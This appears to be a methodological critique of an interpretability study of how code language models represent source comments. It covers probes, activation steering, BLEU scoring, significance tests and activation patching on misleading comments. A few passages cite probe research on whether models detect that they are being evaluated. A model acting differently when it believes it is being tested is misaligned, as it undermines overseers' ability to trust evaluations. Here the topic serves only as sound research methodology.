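The second task, code completion, uses the benchmark *CrossCodeEval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2023). A model receives a source file up to a cursor position and has to finish the current statement. The statement always uses something defined in another file of the same project, such as a class or method, so the benchmark also provides snippets from other files. The Java part has 2,139 cases from 239 projects, and the missing code averages 14.5 tokens.

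Code match counts a completion as correct only if it is identical to the original. Identifier match compares only the names in the two, in order. If the original is `log.record(average, 2);` and the model writes `log.record(average, 3);`, the names match but the code does not. Neither score involves running the program, so a different but equally correct statement can count as a failure.

Imani and colleagues found comments in 1,046 of the Java cases and sampled 281.

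| Concept | Match | Code, off | General, off | Reasoning, off | Code, on | General, on | Reasoning, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any comment (281) | Code | 39 → 37 | 51 → 51 | 39 → 37 | 36 → 29 | 45 → 48 | 32 → 33 |
| | Names | 91 → 87 | 88 → 86 | 78 → 69 | 87 → 81 | 82 → 79 | 66 → 66 |
| Javadoc (227) | Code | 28 → 28 | 37 → 37 | 29 → 26 | 36 → 29 | 45 → 49 | 32 → 31 |
| | Names | 69 → 65 | 67 → 65 | 62 → 56 | 87 → 82 | 82 → 79 | 66 → 66 |
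| Inline (270) | Code | 38 → 35 | 49 → 52 | 39 → 36 | 36 → 28 | 45 → 46 | 32 → 31 |
| | Names | 89 → 82 | 85 → 84 | 77 → 67 | 87 → 80 | 82 → 78 | 66 → 71 |
| Multiline (97) | Code | 13 → 14 | 15 → 14 | 13 → 11 | 36 → 29 | 45 → 47 | 32 → 38 |
| | Names | 33 → 31 | 32 → 31 | 26 → 28 | 87 → 81 | 82 → 81 | 66 → 78 |

Imani and colleagues write that deactivation caused losses of up to 15 percent in this task. The 15 percent figure comes from the reasoning model, whose exact completions fell by two, from 13 to 11, when the multiline concept was deactivated.

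Identifier match changed more consistently. Deactivation lowered it in 11 of 12 comparisons, with the largest drop in the reasoning model, which lost 9 of its 78 matches for comments in general. The comment groups overlap heavily, since 270 of the 281 cases have inline comments, so agreement among the groups adds little evidence. Still, the drop in all three models is the best sign across the three tasks that deactivation has a consistent effect.

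Activation lowered the code model's exact completions from 36 to 29, 29, 28 and 29 for the four concepts. These similar results suggest that the four shifts affect this model in much the same way. Deactivation also lowered its score slightly. The drop in both directions could mean that the normal level of the comment signal is best, or that any shift of this size disturbs completion.

The largest gain came from activating the multiline comment concept in the reasoning model. Identifier matches rose from 66 to 78, equal to the model's score on the same cases with their comments, and exact completions rose from 32 to 38, compared with 39 with comments. These results are consistent with the idea that activating the concept can replace the comments. However, activating the general comment concept, which should also cover multiline comments, left identifier matches at 66.

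The way the benchmark's cases were selected complicates the comparison between commented and stripped code. Ding and colleagues discarded cases that a small model, StarCoderBase-1B, could complete exactly from the current file alone, because names or comments might have revealed the answer. The benchmark therefore probably lacks the cases where a comment is most useful.

Second, Ding and colleagues put the snippets from other files into the prompt as comments. If Imani and colleagues kept this format and removed comments from the finished prompt, they also removed the snippets. That seems unlikely, because snippets raised exact completions in Java by 6 to 8 percentage points in the original study, while removing comments lowered the models' scores in *Inside Out* by only 1 to 2.5 points. If Imani and colleagues instead removed comments before adding the snippets, the "comment-free" prompts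 still contained commented-out code, and activation would have added a comment signal to text that already had comments.

### Refinement and its two BLEU scores

In code refinement, a model receives code and a reviewer's comment on it, and has to produce the revised code. The reviewer's comment is part of the instructions and separate from any comments in the code. The task follows *Exploring the Potential of ChatGPT in Automated Code Refinement* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2023). *Exploring the Potential of Llama Models in Automated Code Refinement* (Caumartin, Qin and colleagues, 2024) repeats that study with other models and gives a typical example. A reviewer points out that a setting is either true or false, so its default should be `False` rather than an empty string. The revision changes only that value.

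Imani and colleagues found only 103 usable records with comments in a collection of 14,945, after excluding those where the revision changed only comments. They sampled 81, of which 66 have inline comments, 17 have multiline comments and none has Javadoc.

The main score is BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts how many short sequences of tokens the output shares with the expected answer:

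$$\mathrm{BLEU} = B \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4} .$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of $n$-token sequences in the output that also occur in the expected answer, counting each sequence at most as many times as it occurs in that answer. The factor $B$ lowers the score if the output is shorter than the expected answer and is 1 otherwise. Papers usually multiply the result by 100.

BLEU drops sharply when a model adds text around its answer. Suppose the expected code has 40 tokens, and the model reproduces it perfectly but adds 360 tokens of explanation that share nothing with it. The n-gram precisions $p_1$ to $p_4$ are then 40/400, 39/399, 38/398 and 37/397, which give a BLEU score of about 9.7 out of 100.

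Guo and colleagues introduced a trimmed version of BLEU to deal with this. According to Caumartin and colleagues, it uses the first and last lines of the expected code to find the matching part of the output, then computes BLEU on that part alone. In the example above, the trimmed score would be 100.

| Concept | Score | Code, off | General, off | Reasoning, off | Code, on | General, on | Reasoning, on |
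|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any comment (81) | BLEU | 70.5 → 45.9 | 82.8 → 66.3 | 72.9 → 8.3 | 57.5 → 44.8 | 62.9 → 68.6 | 59.8 → 7.0 |
| | Trimmed | 81.0 → 81.9 | 86.7 → 81.1 | 77.8 → 77.9 | 62.9 → 81.9 | 64.7 → 82.3 | 61.1 → 55.2 |
| Inline (66) | BLEU | 71.3 → 44.7 | 83.5 → 67.9 | 73.8 → 8.1 | 57.5 → 45.5 | 62.9 → 67.0 | 59.8 → 7.1 |
| | Trimmed | 82.3 → 82.6 | 86.8 → 81.6 | 77.8 → 79.1 | 62.9 → 82.3 | 64.7 → 80.6 | 61.1 → 60.6 |
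| Multiline (17) | BLEU | 66.0 → 40.5 | 80.4 → 60.0 | 70.6 → 6.9 | 57.5 → 44.9 | 62.9 → 65.6 | 59.8 → 7.4 |
| | Trimmed | 76.1 → 77.3 | 85.7 → 75.9 | 72.4 → 82.2 | 62.9 → 82.4 | 64.7 → 78.5 | 61.1 → 59.2 |

In the code model, deactivation lowered ordinary BLEU by about 25 points and left trimmed BLEU almost unchanged. The revised code was apparently about as close to the expected answer as before, but surrounded by more text. Only the general model scored lower on both measures under deactivation. Its trimmed BLEU fell by 5 to 10 points, so the revised code itself may have changed.

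Trimmed BLEU is still a loose measure of quality. *NL in the Middle* (2025), which does not trim its scores, warns that a program can share most of its token sequences with a correct one and still have a subtle bug, while a correct program written differently can score low. In refinement, most of the code stays the same, so even an unchanged copy of the input scores well. *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training* (2022) reports a BLEU of 58.75 for such copies, with no exact matches. On the same dataset, a model with a BLEU of 82.61 matched the expected revision exactly in 30.32 percent of cases.

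Stripping the comments lowered the code model's trimmed BLEU from 81.0 to 62.9, and activation brought it back to 81.9. The general model shows a similar recovery. The researchers don't say whether they also stripped comments from the expected answers, and the results are hard to explain either way. If the expected answers still contained comments, the model's inability to reproduce text missing from its input could explain the drop, but not the recovery, because a single direction can't restore the wording of a deleted comment. If the researchers stripped those comments too, there is no obvious reason for the 18-point drop.

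Even stranger, the code model's two scores were nearly the same after deactivation (45.9 and 81.9) as after activation (44.8 and 81.9), although these are opposite shifts and were applied to different inputs. Anyone repeating the study should first confirm that the activation runs used the stripped prompts, then compare the two runs' outputs one by one.

### The headline range

The 67 percent increase comes from the general model's translations of 12 programs with the Javadoc concept deactivated. The model translated five programs correctly instead of three, which raised its success rate from 25.00 to 41.67 percent.

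Imani and colleagues chose relative change because a rise from 10 to 12 means more than a rise from 90 to 92. But the measure exaggerates small changes from a low start. A gain from three programs to five counts as 67 percent, while the reasoning model's larger gain in the same test, from 8 to 11 of 12, counts as only 37.5 percent. The measure is also lopsided, since going from five back to three is a loss of only 40 percent.

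The −90 percent change comes from 17 records that the reasoning model refined with the multiline concept deactivated. Ordinary BLEU fell from 70.57 to 6.90, while trimmed BLEU rose from 72.44 to 82.23. By the arithmetic above, such a low BLEU would be consistent with outputs that contain largely correct code but are more than ten times as long as that code.

Exact match did not change in this or any other refinement run, so Imani and colleagues left it out of their results. The unchanged score is only weak evidence that steering didn't damage the code, because the model produced almost no exact matches to begin with. An exact match has a BLEU of 100, so this run's average of 6.90 over 17 records allows at most one. Since exact match didn't change, there was at most one before steering too. A trimmed exact match would be more informative. Imani and colleagues adopted that score from Guo and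 colleagues but don't include it in their refinement table.

The translation results support the explanation that extra text lowered the BLEU scores. Deactivating the general comment concept reduced the reasoning model's BLEU in refinement by 89 percent, but the model could still write sensible code: with the same concept deactivated, it translated 37 of 43 programs correctly, four more than without steering. Activating the concept in code stripped of comments also lowered its refinement BLEU, from 59.8 to 7.0, so the score collapses whether the concept is activated or deactivated.

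Steering may have stopped the reasoning model from marking where its reasoning ends, so the scoring program treated the reasoning as part of the answer. The model might also have explained its changes at length or repeated itself. The paper includes no sample outputs, but a handful would probably be enough to tell which of these happened. The extra text would be a real problem for a tool that pastes a model's output straight into a file, but it would not mean the model had lost 90 percent of its coding ability.

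### How much could be chance

Imani and colleagues report no significance tests or confidence intervals for these changes. They say their sample sizes meet "statistical power requirements", but they seem to have used the same survey formula as for the probes, which doesn't show how large an effect a sample can detect.

For translation and completion, a sign test would be simple. It considers only the programs whose result changed. If steering had no systematic effect, each change would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. For a net change of $k$ programs, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is

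$$p_{\min} = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k},$$

which requires that no program changed in the other direction.

| Change | Before and after | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|---|
| General model, translation, Javadoc off | 3 → 5 of 12 | 0.5 |
| Reasoning model, translation, Javadoc off | 8 → 11 of 12 | 0.25 |
| Code model, translation, any comment on | 20 → 26 of 43 | 0.031 |
| Reasoning model, translation, any comment on | 36 → 30 of 43 | 0.031 |
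| Code model, exact completion, any comment on | 36 → 29 of 281 | 0.016 |
| Reasoning model, names in completion, multiline on | 66 → 78 of 281 | 0.0005 |

The change at the top of the headline range is therefore indistinguishable from chance, no matter how the results for individual programs changed. Whether the other changes are distinguishable from chance depends on how many results went the opposite way. If the code model's six extra translations came from eight gains and two losses, the p-value would be 0.11. Thirty gains and 18 losses among the reasoning model's identifier matches would also give about 0.11. The researchers have the individual results, so they could calculate the actual p-values.

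The three results tables contain 108 comparisons. Although many overlap, a few p-values below 0.05 would be unsurprising among that many even if steering had no systematic effect. A strict correction divides 0.05 by 108, which gives a threshold of 0.00046, and the smallest p-value in the table is slightly above it.

BLEU scores fall on a scale, so they need a different test from right-or-wrong results. Caumartin and colleagues compared average BLEU scores with a Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether the scores in one group tend to be higher than in the other. In *Inside Out* the same records appear before and after steering, so a test on the paired differences would be more sensitive. The reasoning model's drop in BLEU is so large and consistent that it would surely be statistically significant. Its 10-point rise in trimmed BLEU might not be, because a single record going from 0 to 100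 would raise the average of the 17 records by 6 points.

The paper also contradicts itself about the reasoning model's temperature. The setup section says it was 0.6, following the developers' advice for avoiding endless repetition, and 0 for the other two models. The section on threats to validity says all runs used 0. At 0.6, the model picks each token partly at random, so two runs on the same prompts can differ even without steering. The researchers ran each experiment only once, and several runs without steering would show how much of a change such as 36 to 30 is random variation. At 0, the model doesn't pick tokens at random, but it is more likely to repeat itself endlessly, and steering could make that worse.

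### Steering compared with deleting the comments

Deleting comments is a simple way to test what they do for a model. The table below sums the three models' results for comments in general, so each program counts three times. For trimmed BLEU, it shows the three models' average.

| Score | With comments | Comments deleted | Concept off | Comments deleted, concept on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct translations, of 129 | 72 | 74 | 81 | 78 |
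| Exact completions, of 843 | 129 | 113 | 125 | 110 |
| Completions with matching names, of 843 | 257 | 235 | 242 | 226 |
| Trimmed BLEU in refinement | 81.8 | 62.9 | 80.3 | 73.1 |

In translation, comments barely changed the total, while both kinds of steering raised it. The gains in these results therefore don't come from making commented code look uncommented or uncommented code look commented.

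Completion is the task where deactivation most resembles deletion. Deleting comments reduced identifier matches by 22 and deactivating the concept reduced them by 15, with a loss in every model. The models may use a comment signal when they choose names, and some of the benefit may survive deactivation because the comment text is still there. But there was no comparison with random shifts of the same size, so the 15 lost matches could equally be due to general disturbance. Activation also failed to undo the effect of deletion, and moved the completion totals further from the level with comments.

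In refinement, deletion had a large effect on trimmed BLEU and deactivation had a small one. If the expected answers kept their comments, the effect of deletion is weak evidence about the quality of the revised code.

The clearest case where activating a concept made a model treat code stripped of comments like commented code is limited to one concept (multiline comments), one model (the reasoning model) and one task (code completion).

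### Advice for developers and tool builders

Imani and colleagues advise developers to write a mix of Javadoc, inline and multiline comments, because each model may depend on different types. They say, for example, that deactivating Javadoc improved the general model in completion and harmed it in refinement, but their results don't support either claim. In completion, the general model's exact matches stayed at 37 and its identifier matches fell from 67 to 65. In refinement, none of the sampled records contained Javadoc.

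In completion, the code model matched 4 more identifiers when the code had comments, the general model 6 more and the reasoning model 12 more. These results count against the paper's suggestion that the code model is the best choice for developers who want to make full use of comments. The paper based that suggestion on the comment probes, which gave their highest readings in the code model.

The paper recommends that tool builders adapt comments to the model, for instance by inserting short inline comments for the general model and fuller documentation for the code model, but none of its experiments inserted comments. Even the indirect evidence is mixed. Activating the inline concept in stripped code raised the general model's translations from 18 to 21 but lowered its identifier matches from 82 to 78. The evidence for Javadoc in the code model is equally weak, since deactivating the Javadoc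 concept reduced translations only from eight to seven and did not reduce exact completions.

Another suggestion is to steer models directly, which could improve them on a particular task with little compute and no retraining. The same setting can help one task and harm another. Activating the comment concept gave the code model six more translations and seven fewer exact completions. A tool builder would therefore have to choose the setting for each task on one set of examples and confirm it on another. Imani and colleagues tried all their settings on just one set of examples per task, so the best results in their tables are probably somewhat better than the same settings would achieve on new examples.

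In these tests, keeping existing comments improved completion slightly, by about 2 percentage points on exact matches and 2.6 on identifiers, and made no clear difference to translation. This is modest evidence for leaving comments in code when asking a model to complete it. The tests don't show which type of comment to write, and the case for documenting code for human readers doesn't depend on them.

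### Other models, languages and programs

Imani and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not hold for other model families. Translation success varies widely between models, from 16 to 87 percent on one set of CodeNet translations in *CodeTransBenchmark* (2026). Steering can do little to improve a model that already translates nearly everything correctly, and a model that fails on most programs may fail for reasons unrelated to comments.

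The three models tested are also dated, and the newer Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models may represent comments differently or depend on them less. The tests used compressed versions of the models, and the uncompressed versions might respond differently to steering.

The researchers expect the method to work for languages other than Java, which is plausible, but the concept would need a new definition for each language. Python programmers, for example, usually document functions with strings that remain in the running program, so removing them isn't quite the same as removing Javadoc.

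The models may also have memorised some of the benchmark answers. Ding and colleagues used projects created between March and June 2023 so that models released before mid-2023 could not have been trained on them, but the Qwen2.5 models were released later. Imani and colleagues argue that changing hidden states rather than prompts reduces this risk. But the steered model still receives the benchmark's code, and if it has memorised the answer, steering may simply interfere with recalling it.

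Finally, the programs in the translation tests are much simpler than most working software. Pan and colleagues also tried two real projects, removing all comments so that the code would fit within the models' input limits. GPT-4 translated 8.1 percent of the pieces correctly, and the other six models translated none. Comments that explain how distant parts of a project fit together could matter far more in such code than in a short, self-contained program.

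## Which tasks activate the comment concept most

The steering tests used different programs for each task, so a difference between translation and completion could come from the programs. Imani and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, without steering, that kept the code the same and changed only the instruction. They used the comment probes to measure whether, for example, a request for a summary produces a stronger comment signal than a request for a bug fix.

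### Ten instructions for the same code

The researchers chose ten tasks from a survey of 191 software engineering benchmarks, keeping tasks whose main input is source code. They wrote one short instruction for each task and combined it with every snippet in a fixed set. For each prompt, they applied every layer's probe to that layer's hidden state and recorded the probability of "comment". The reading for task $t$ is the average over the $n$ snippets and 64 layers:

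$$A_t = \frac{1}{64\,n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{\ell=1}^{64} P_\ell\big(e_\ell(t, c_i)\big) ,$$

where $e_\ell(t, c_i)$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ for instruction $t$ and snippet $c_i$. Each cell below gives the readings for the code, general and reasoning models, in that order.

| Task | Any comment | Javadoc | Inline | Multiline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 0.70, 0.25, 0.63 | 0.80, 0.50, 0.47 | 0.79, 0.58, 0.64 | 0.56, 0.55, 0.51 |
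| Review | 0.83, 0.49, 0.65 | 0.82, 0.47, 0.41 | 0.78, 0.72, 0.38 | 0.50, 0.47, 0.23 |
| Documentation | 0.75, 0.45, 0.58 | 0.86, 0.45, 0.35 | 0.54, 0.51, 0.38 | 0.32, 0.30, 0.18 |
| Fault localization | 0.77, 0.45, 0.62 | 0.35, 0.51, 0.44 | 0.36, 0.59, 0.51 | 0.27, 0.37, 0.21 |
| Test generation | 0.79, 0.49, 0.55 | 0.60, 0.46, 0.34 | 0.62, 0.67, 0.38 | 0.61, 0.44, 0.29 |
| Vulnerability detection | 0.79, 0.53, 0.64 | 0.33, 0.48, 0.43 | 0.36, 0.61, 0.50 | 0.43, 0.40, 0.38 |
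| Refactoring | 0.80, 0.36, 0.58 | 0.63, 0.40, 0.36 | 0.57, 0.62, 0.37 | 0.38, 0.29, 0.21 |
| Repair | 0.75, 0.33, 0.60 | 0.50, 0.43, 0.38 | 0.49, 0.59, 0.39 | 0.29, 0.31, 0.16 |
| Translation | 0.75, 0.42, 0.58 | 0.56, 0.39, 0.34 | 0.51, 0.60, 0.49 | 0.51, 0.46, 0.22 |
| Completion | 0.67, 0.43, 0.55 | 0.52, 0.47, 0.40 | 0.44, 0.49, 0.36 | 0.26, 0.25, 0.20 |

Imani and colleagues conclude that activation depends on the task and is highest for summarization and lowest for completion. Summarization has the highest activation in 5 of the 12 combinations of model and concept, and completion has the lowest in 6, including one tie with test generation. The highest single value is 0.86, for Javadoc in the code model during documentation, and the lowest is 0.16, for multiline comments in the reasoning model during repair.

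Every task used the same snippets, so for a given model and concept, differences between tasks can't come from the code. Some of these differences are large. The code model's Javadoc reading is at least 0.80 for summarization, review and documentation, which all require prose about the code, and at most 0.35 for fault localization and vulnerability detection.

The general model doesn't show this pattern. Its Javadoc readings range only from 0.39 to 0.51, and the highest is for fault localization. The rank correlation between the two models' Javadoc readings is −0.24, so tasks that rank high in one tend, if anything, to rank low in the other. The general model's lowest reading for comments in general, 0.25, is for summarization, even though summarization ranks first most often overall.

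Comparisons between models are even less certain. The paper says that the code model has the highest activation for every concept, but later says that activation for inline comments is highest in the general model. For inline comments, the code model has the higher peak (0.79 against 0.72), but the general model has the higher reading in seven of the ten tasks. Each model also has its own probes, with their own weights and cut-offs, so 0.6 in one model may not mean the same as 0.6 in another.

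### Low readings for code that has comments

The researchers built the fixed set for each concept by merging their samples of commented code from the three steering tasks. Of the 120 readings, 65 are below 0.5, including all ten Javadoc readings in the reasoning model. Nearly all should be well above 0.5 if the probes worked on these prompts as they did on the Apache files. Some of the low readings may be correct, because a completion case could enter the sample even if the only comments were in the accompanying snippets from other files. But this can hardly explain low readings in more than half of the table.

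A more likely reason is that the prompts differ from the probes' training data, which consisted of whole Java files without instructions. Most of the snippets here (281 of 405 for comments in general and 227 of 239 for Javadoc) come from the completion benchmark and break off in the middle of a statement. The probes therefore read an unfinished statement instead of the usual closing brace or, if the researchers used the models' chat format, a marker that opens the answer. Most of the files that the models had to summarize, test and review were also incomplete.

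Averaging over all layers can also let inaccurate probes change the ranking. For steering, the researchers skipped layers where a probe's accuracy was below 84 percent, but they mention no such threshold for this average. For example, if half of the layers have accurate probes, those probes might average 0.9 under one instruction while the others average 0.2, for an overall average of 0.55. Under a second instruction, both groups might average 0.7, so the overall average would be 0.70. The second instruction would rank higher, even though the accurate probes gave a higher probability under the first.

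Probabilities are also a poor measure of activation strength. If a probe's score rises from −1 to 2, its probability rises from 0.27 to 0.88. If the score rises by the same amount from 5 to 8, the probability barely changes, because it was already above 0.99. Averaging the scores instead would avoid this, though they would first need to be scaled so that layers with large weights don't dominate.

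The paper reports no readings for the same snippets without an instruction, so it is unclear whether completion lowers the comment signal or raises it less than the other tasks do.

### The task or the wording

The paper prints only one instruction: "Fix the bug in the following code snippet to make it work as intended." The word "following" implies that the instruction came before the code, so the last token's hidden state can carry information about the instruction as well as the comments. An instruction for documentation would almost certainly contain words such as "document" or "comment", and a probe that responds partly to English prose about code could pick these up.

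The code model's Javadoc reading of 0.86 could also come from the Javadoc it is about to write. A request for documentation should lead the model to write a comment next, and the hidden state at the end of the prompt helps determine what it writes.

Imani and colleagues used only one wording per task because, they argued, small changes in phrasing have limited effect. The studies they cite for this include *Do Advanced Language Models Eliminate the Need for Prompt Engineering* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which compared prompting techniques on OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-mini. One technique, a team of agents that write and test code, raised GPT-4o's success in code generation from 90.4 to 96.3 percent. Without the feedback from running tests, success dropped to 87.8 percent. Wang and colleagues conclude that the feedback matters and the wording has minimal impact.

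That study measured the models' answers, not their hidden states, and it didn't compare several phrasings of the same instruction. The form of the prompt made a large difference in one of its tests, where GPT-4o translated Python functions into Java. It scored zero with a plain instruction and 77.6 percent after seeing one example, largely because the example showed the required format.

Other evidence on whether wording changes a model's answers is mixed. *Can Language Models Go Beyond Coding?* (2025) found that Qwen3-max repaired software packages about equally well under most variants of a prompt. *From Failing to Passing* (2026) lists studies in which small changes to a description led models to write incorrect code. Two wordings can also lead to the same answer through different hidden states, so stable answers would not show that the hidden states are stable.

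Evidence from hidden states gives more reason for concern. Heo and colleagues, whom Imani and colleagues cite in support of steering, trained probes to predict whether a model would follow an instruction. The probes worked on new tasks but performed near chance on new types of instruction. The direction the researchers found was related to how the prompts were phrased.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) tested the effect of wording more directly, using the concept of whether a model recognises that someone is testing it. Noël wrote six ways to present a prompt as a test and six ways to present it as ordinary use, then combined them into 36 pairs around identical task text. For each pair, the direction was the difference between the mean hidden states for the two wordings. In four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between a model's size and its score ranged from −0.99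 to +0.94, depending only on the pair. Differences between models accounted for 0.8 percent of the variance in scores.

Noël built a new direction for each pair of wordings, whereas Imani and colleagues kept their probes fixed and changed the instruction, so the size of the effect may not carry over to comments. But even a small effect would matter for some of the readings. For comments in general in the code model, the ten readings have a standard deviation of only about 0.05. If rewording an instruction typically moved the reading by that much, wording alone could produce all the differences between tasks.

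If each task has only one wording, no later calculation can separate the effect of the task from the effect of the wording. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. Their probes distinguished three types of reasoning in Qwen3-14B with 100 percent accuracy, but each type came from a different dataset. When they removed information about dataset, answer length and number of answer options from the hidden states, accuracy fell to chance. They conclude that the probes detected only task format. But because each dataset corresponded to one type of reasoning, removing the dataset information would also have removed any signal about reasoning.

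Imani and colleagues could run one useful check with material they already have, by repeating the experiment on the stripped versions of the snippets. Let $s_t$ be the probe's average score under instruction $t$. The effect of the comments themselves is then

$$D_t = s_t^{\mathrm{commented}} - s_t^{\mathrm{stripped}} .$$

Suppose documentation gives scores of 4.0 with comments and 3.5 without, while repair gives 1.0 and −2.0. Documentation has the higher scores, but its $D_t$ is only 0.5, compared with 3.0 for repair. Most of documentation's high score would come from the instruction or the expected answer, and the comments in the code would have a larger effect during repair.

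### Readings and steering effects

If the readings measured how much a model relies on comments, deactivating the concept should affect tasks with higher readings more. Only translation and completion appear in both experiments. Refinement resembles review, repair and refactoring but uses a different instruction from all three.

Translation has the higher reading in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and concept. The table shows the number of combinations in which the task with the higher reading also changed more when the concept was deactivated. The last column gives the number expected if readings and effects were unrelated, given that translation is usually higher on both.

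| Measure of the steering effect | Agreement | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Relative change, exact completions | 6 of 12 | 7.5 |
| Relative change, matching names | 7 of 12 | 8 |
| Percentage points, exact completions | 8 of 12 | 8.5 |

Agreement is slightly below the expected number on every measure. The largest relative change in translation, 67 percent, came from deactivating Javadoc in the general model, where translation has the lowest Javadoc reading of the ten tasks. That change amounts to only two programs, and the 12 combinations share much of their code, so the comparison can't rule out a link. Still, the readings have not been shown to predict where comments matter.

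Even a clear link between a task's probe score and the effect of deactivation would be hard to interpret, because deactivation requires a larger shift when the score is higher. Results on tasks with high probe scores might change more simply because the shift disturbs the model more.

The paper nevertheless suggests that tools could adapt comments to the task, based partly on these readings. A tool builder would learn more by adding and removing comments for each task and measuring the results.

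### Separating the task from its wording

A better experiment would use several wordings for each task, some of which mention comments and some of which don't. For example:

| Task | No mention of comments | Mentions comments |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization | Explain what this code does. | Explain what this code and its comments say. |
| Repair | Fix the bug in this code. | Fix the bug in this code, using its comments as a guide. |

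If readings depend mainly on the task, both summarization prompts should score above both repair prompts. If they depend mainly on the wording, the two prompts that mention comments should score above the other two.

More snippets would not make up for too few wordings, because every snippet in a task shares the same instruction. In a simple model where task and wording have independent effects, the reliability of a comparison between tasks with $k$ wordings each is

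$$R(k) = \frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{task}}^2}{\sigma_{\mathrm{task}}^2 + \sigma_{\mathrm{wording}}^2 / k} .$$

If tasks and wordings cause equal variation, $R$ is 0.5 with one wording and 0.8 with four. Noël used a fuller version of this formula to compare models, and estimated that reaching 0.8 takes nine or ten wordings under favourable assumptions. For the Qwen2.5 models as measured, no number of wordings would have been enough.

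The researchers would also need to retrain the probes on prompts that include instructions. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) shows how much retraining can change a probe's results. Its probes read the last token in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. When Devbunova rewrote user requests in the format of benchmark questions, the probes misclassified 94.5 percent of them. Retraining on data that included both classes in both formats reduced the error to 7.2 percent. The two classes still came from different collections of text, so the retrained probes may have learned to recognise the collections. A study of comments can avoid this problem by pairing every instruction with both the commented and the stripped version of each file.

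To check that the new probes don't depend on particular phrases, researchers can train them on all wordings but one and test them on the one left out. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) did this with five wordings of an instruction and kept the test and training material separate. In early layers, the AUC for one held-out wording was as low as 0.404. This is worse than guessing, which would give 0.5, and means that the direction learned from the other four wordings ranked pairs of examples wrongly more often than correctly.

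Probes sometimes work well under conditions they were not trained on. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) trained probes under one prompting condition to identify which of five hidden concepts a model had learned during fine-tuning, then tested them under the others. The concepts remained detectable across many conditions. A similar experiment for comments would train a probe on each of the ten tasks and test it on all ten. High accuracy throughout would mean that the comment signal takes much the same form in every task.

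Well-trained probes should then give probabilities near 1 for commented code and near 0 for stripped code, whatever the instruction. Because these probabilities would hardly differ between tasks, the researchers would have to compare $D_t$ instead. They would need to measure it relative to the ordinary spread of scores, and only at layers where the probes are accurate. If summarization still had the largest $D_t$ across most wordings, that would be good evidence that the task itself strengthens the comment signal.

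## Tracing a misleading comment through the model's layers

A comment probe can detect whether a program has comments, but not whether the words of a particular comment affect the model's answer. Activation patching can test this by copying a hidden state from one run of a model into another. Abdelsalam and colleagues used it on Python code whose comments or names contradict what the code does.

### Copying a hidden state between runs

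This function follows the pattern of an example in their study:

```python
# Returns True if n is even.
def compute(n):
    return n % 2 == 0
```

The call `compute(4)` returns `True`. If "even" in the comment becomes "odd", the call still returns `True`, but a model that follows the comment will predict `False`. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the method as three runs. For this example they would be:

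1. Run the model on the source program, which has the accurate comment, and save its hidden states.
2. Run it on the destination program, which has the misleading comment, and record the output.
3. Run it on the destination program again, but replace the hidden state at one layer and one token position with the saved one.

The measure is the margin $m$ between two candidate answers. Here it is the model's raw score, or logit, for `True` minus its logit for `False`. The recovery score is the share of the gap between the two programs that the patch closes:

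$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{destination}}}{m_{\text{source}} - m_{\text{destination}}} .$$

Suppose the margin is 2 with the accurate comment and −1 with the misleading one. Copying the hidden state of "even" into the position of "odd" at some layer raises the margin from −1 to 1.4, so the recovery is $2.4/3 = 0.8$. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the margin from the source program.

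When the two programs give nearly the same margin, tiny changes can produce high scores. Abdelsalam and colleagues therefore required the margins to differ by at least 0.1 logits. This threshold is still lenient, since a 0.1 difference changes the odds between two answers by only about 10 percent.

Patching also needs programs whose tokens line up. If a model encodes "even" as one token and its replacement as two, every later token moves by one position, and the patch would insert the hidden state of a different word. For this reason, *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) left out edits that changed the number of tokens, and *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of drug names, kept only prompts of equal length. Abdelsalam and colleagues chose changes that kept the token count the same in every model they tested.

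The direction of the patch also determines what it tests. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that copying a hidden state from the accurate program into the misleading one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the right behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. If a model needs information from two places at once, restoring only one does nothing, but corrupting either one breaks the answer. When either place is enough by itself, restoring one fixes the answer and corrupting only one has no effect. Abdelsalam and colleagues patched in both directions and found similar patterns.

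### Code that contradicts its comment or name

The study has 45 sets of three short functions. In the example above, the set would be:

| Version | Comment | Code | Result of `compute(4)` | Result the comment suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | even | `== 0` | `True` | `True` |
| Cue changed | odd | `== 0` | `True` | `False` |
| Code changed | even | `== 1` | `False` | `True` |

The "cue" can be a comment or a name. Abdelsalam and colleagues say they added a comment describing the whole function "where necessary", but they don't report how many sets have the contradiction in a comment or give separate results for comments and names. The findings are therefore about misleading text in general, and the effect of comments alone could be larger or smaller. The snippets are public, so others could count those sets and analyze them separately.

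The researchers tested CodeLlama-7B-Python and the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two tasks. In output prediction, the model predicts what a snippet returns, and in unit-test generation, it generates three assertions, which are lines such as `assert compute(4) == True` that fail if the function returns anything else. The table shows the share of predictions that were correct and the share of assertions that passed when run.

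| Model | Predictions, aligned | Predictions, cue changed | Assertions, aligned | Assertions, cue changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 88.9% | 44.4% | 81.5% | 49.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 84.4% | 64.4% | 89.6% | 71.1% |
| Mistral | 73.3% | 33.3% | 77.8% | 50.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | 77.8% | 35.6% | 83.0% | 62.5% |

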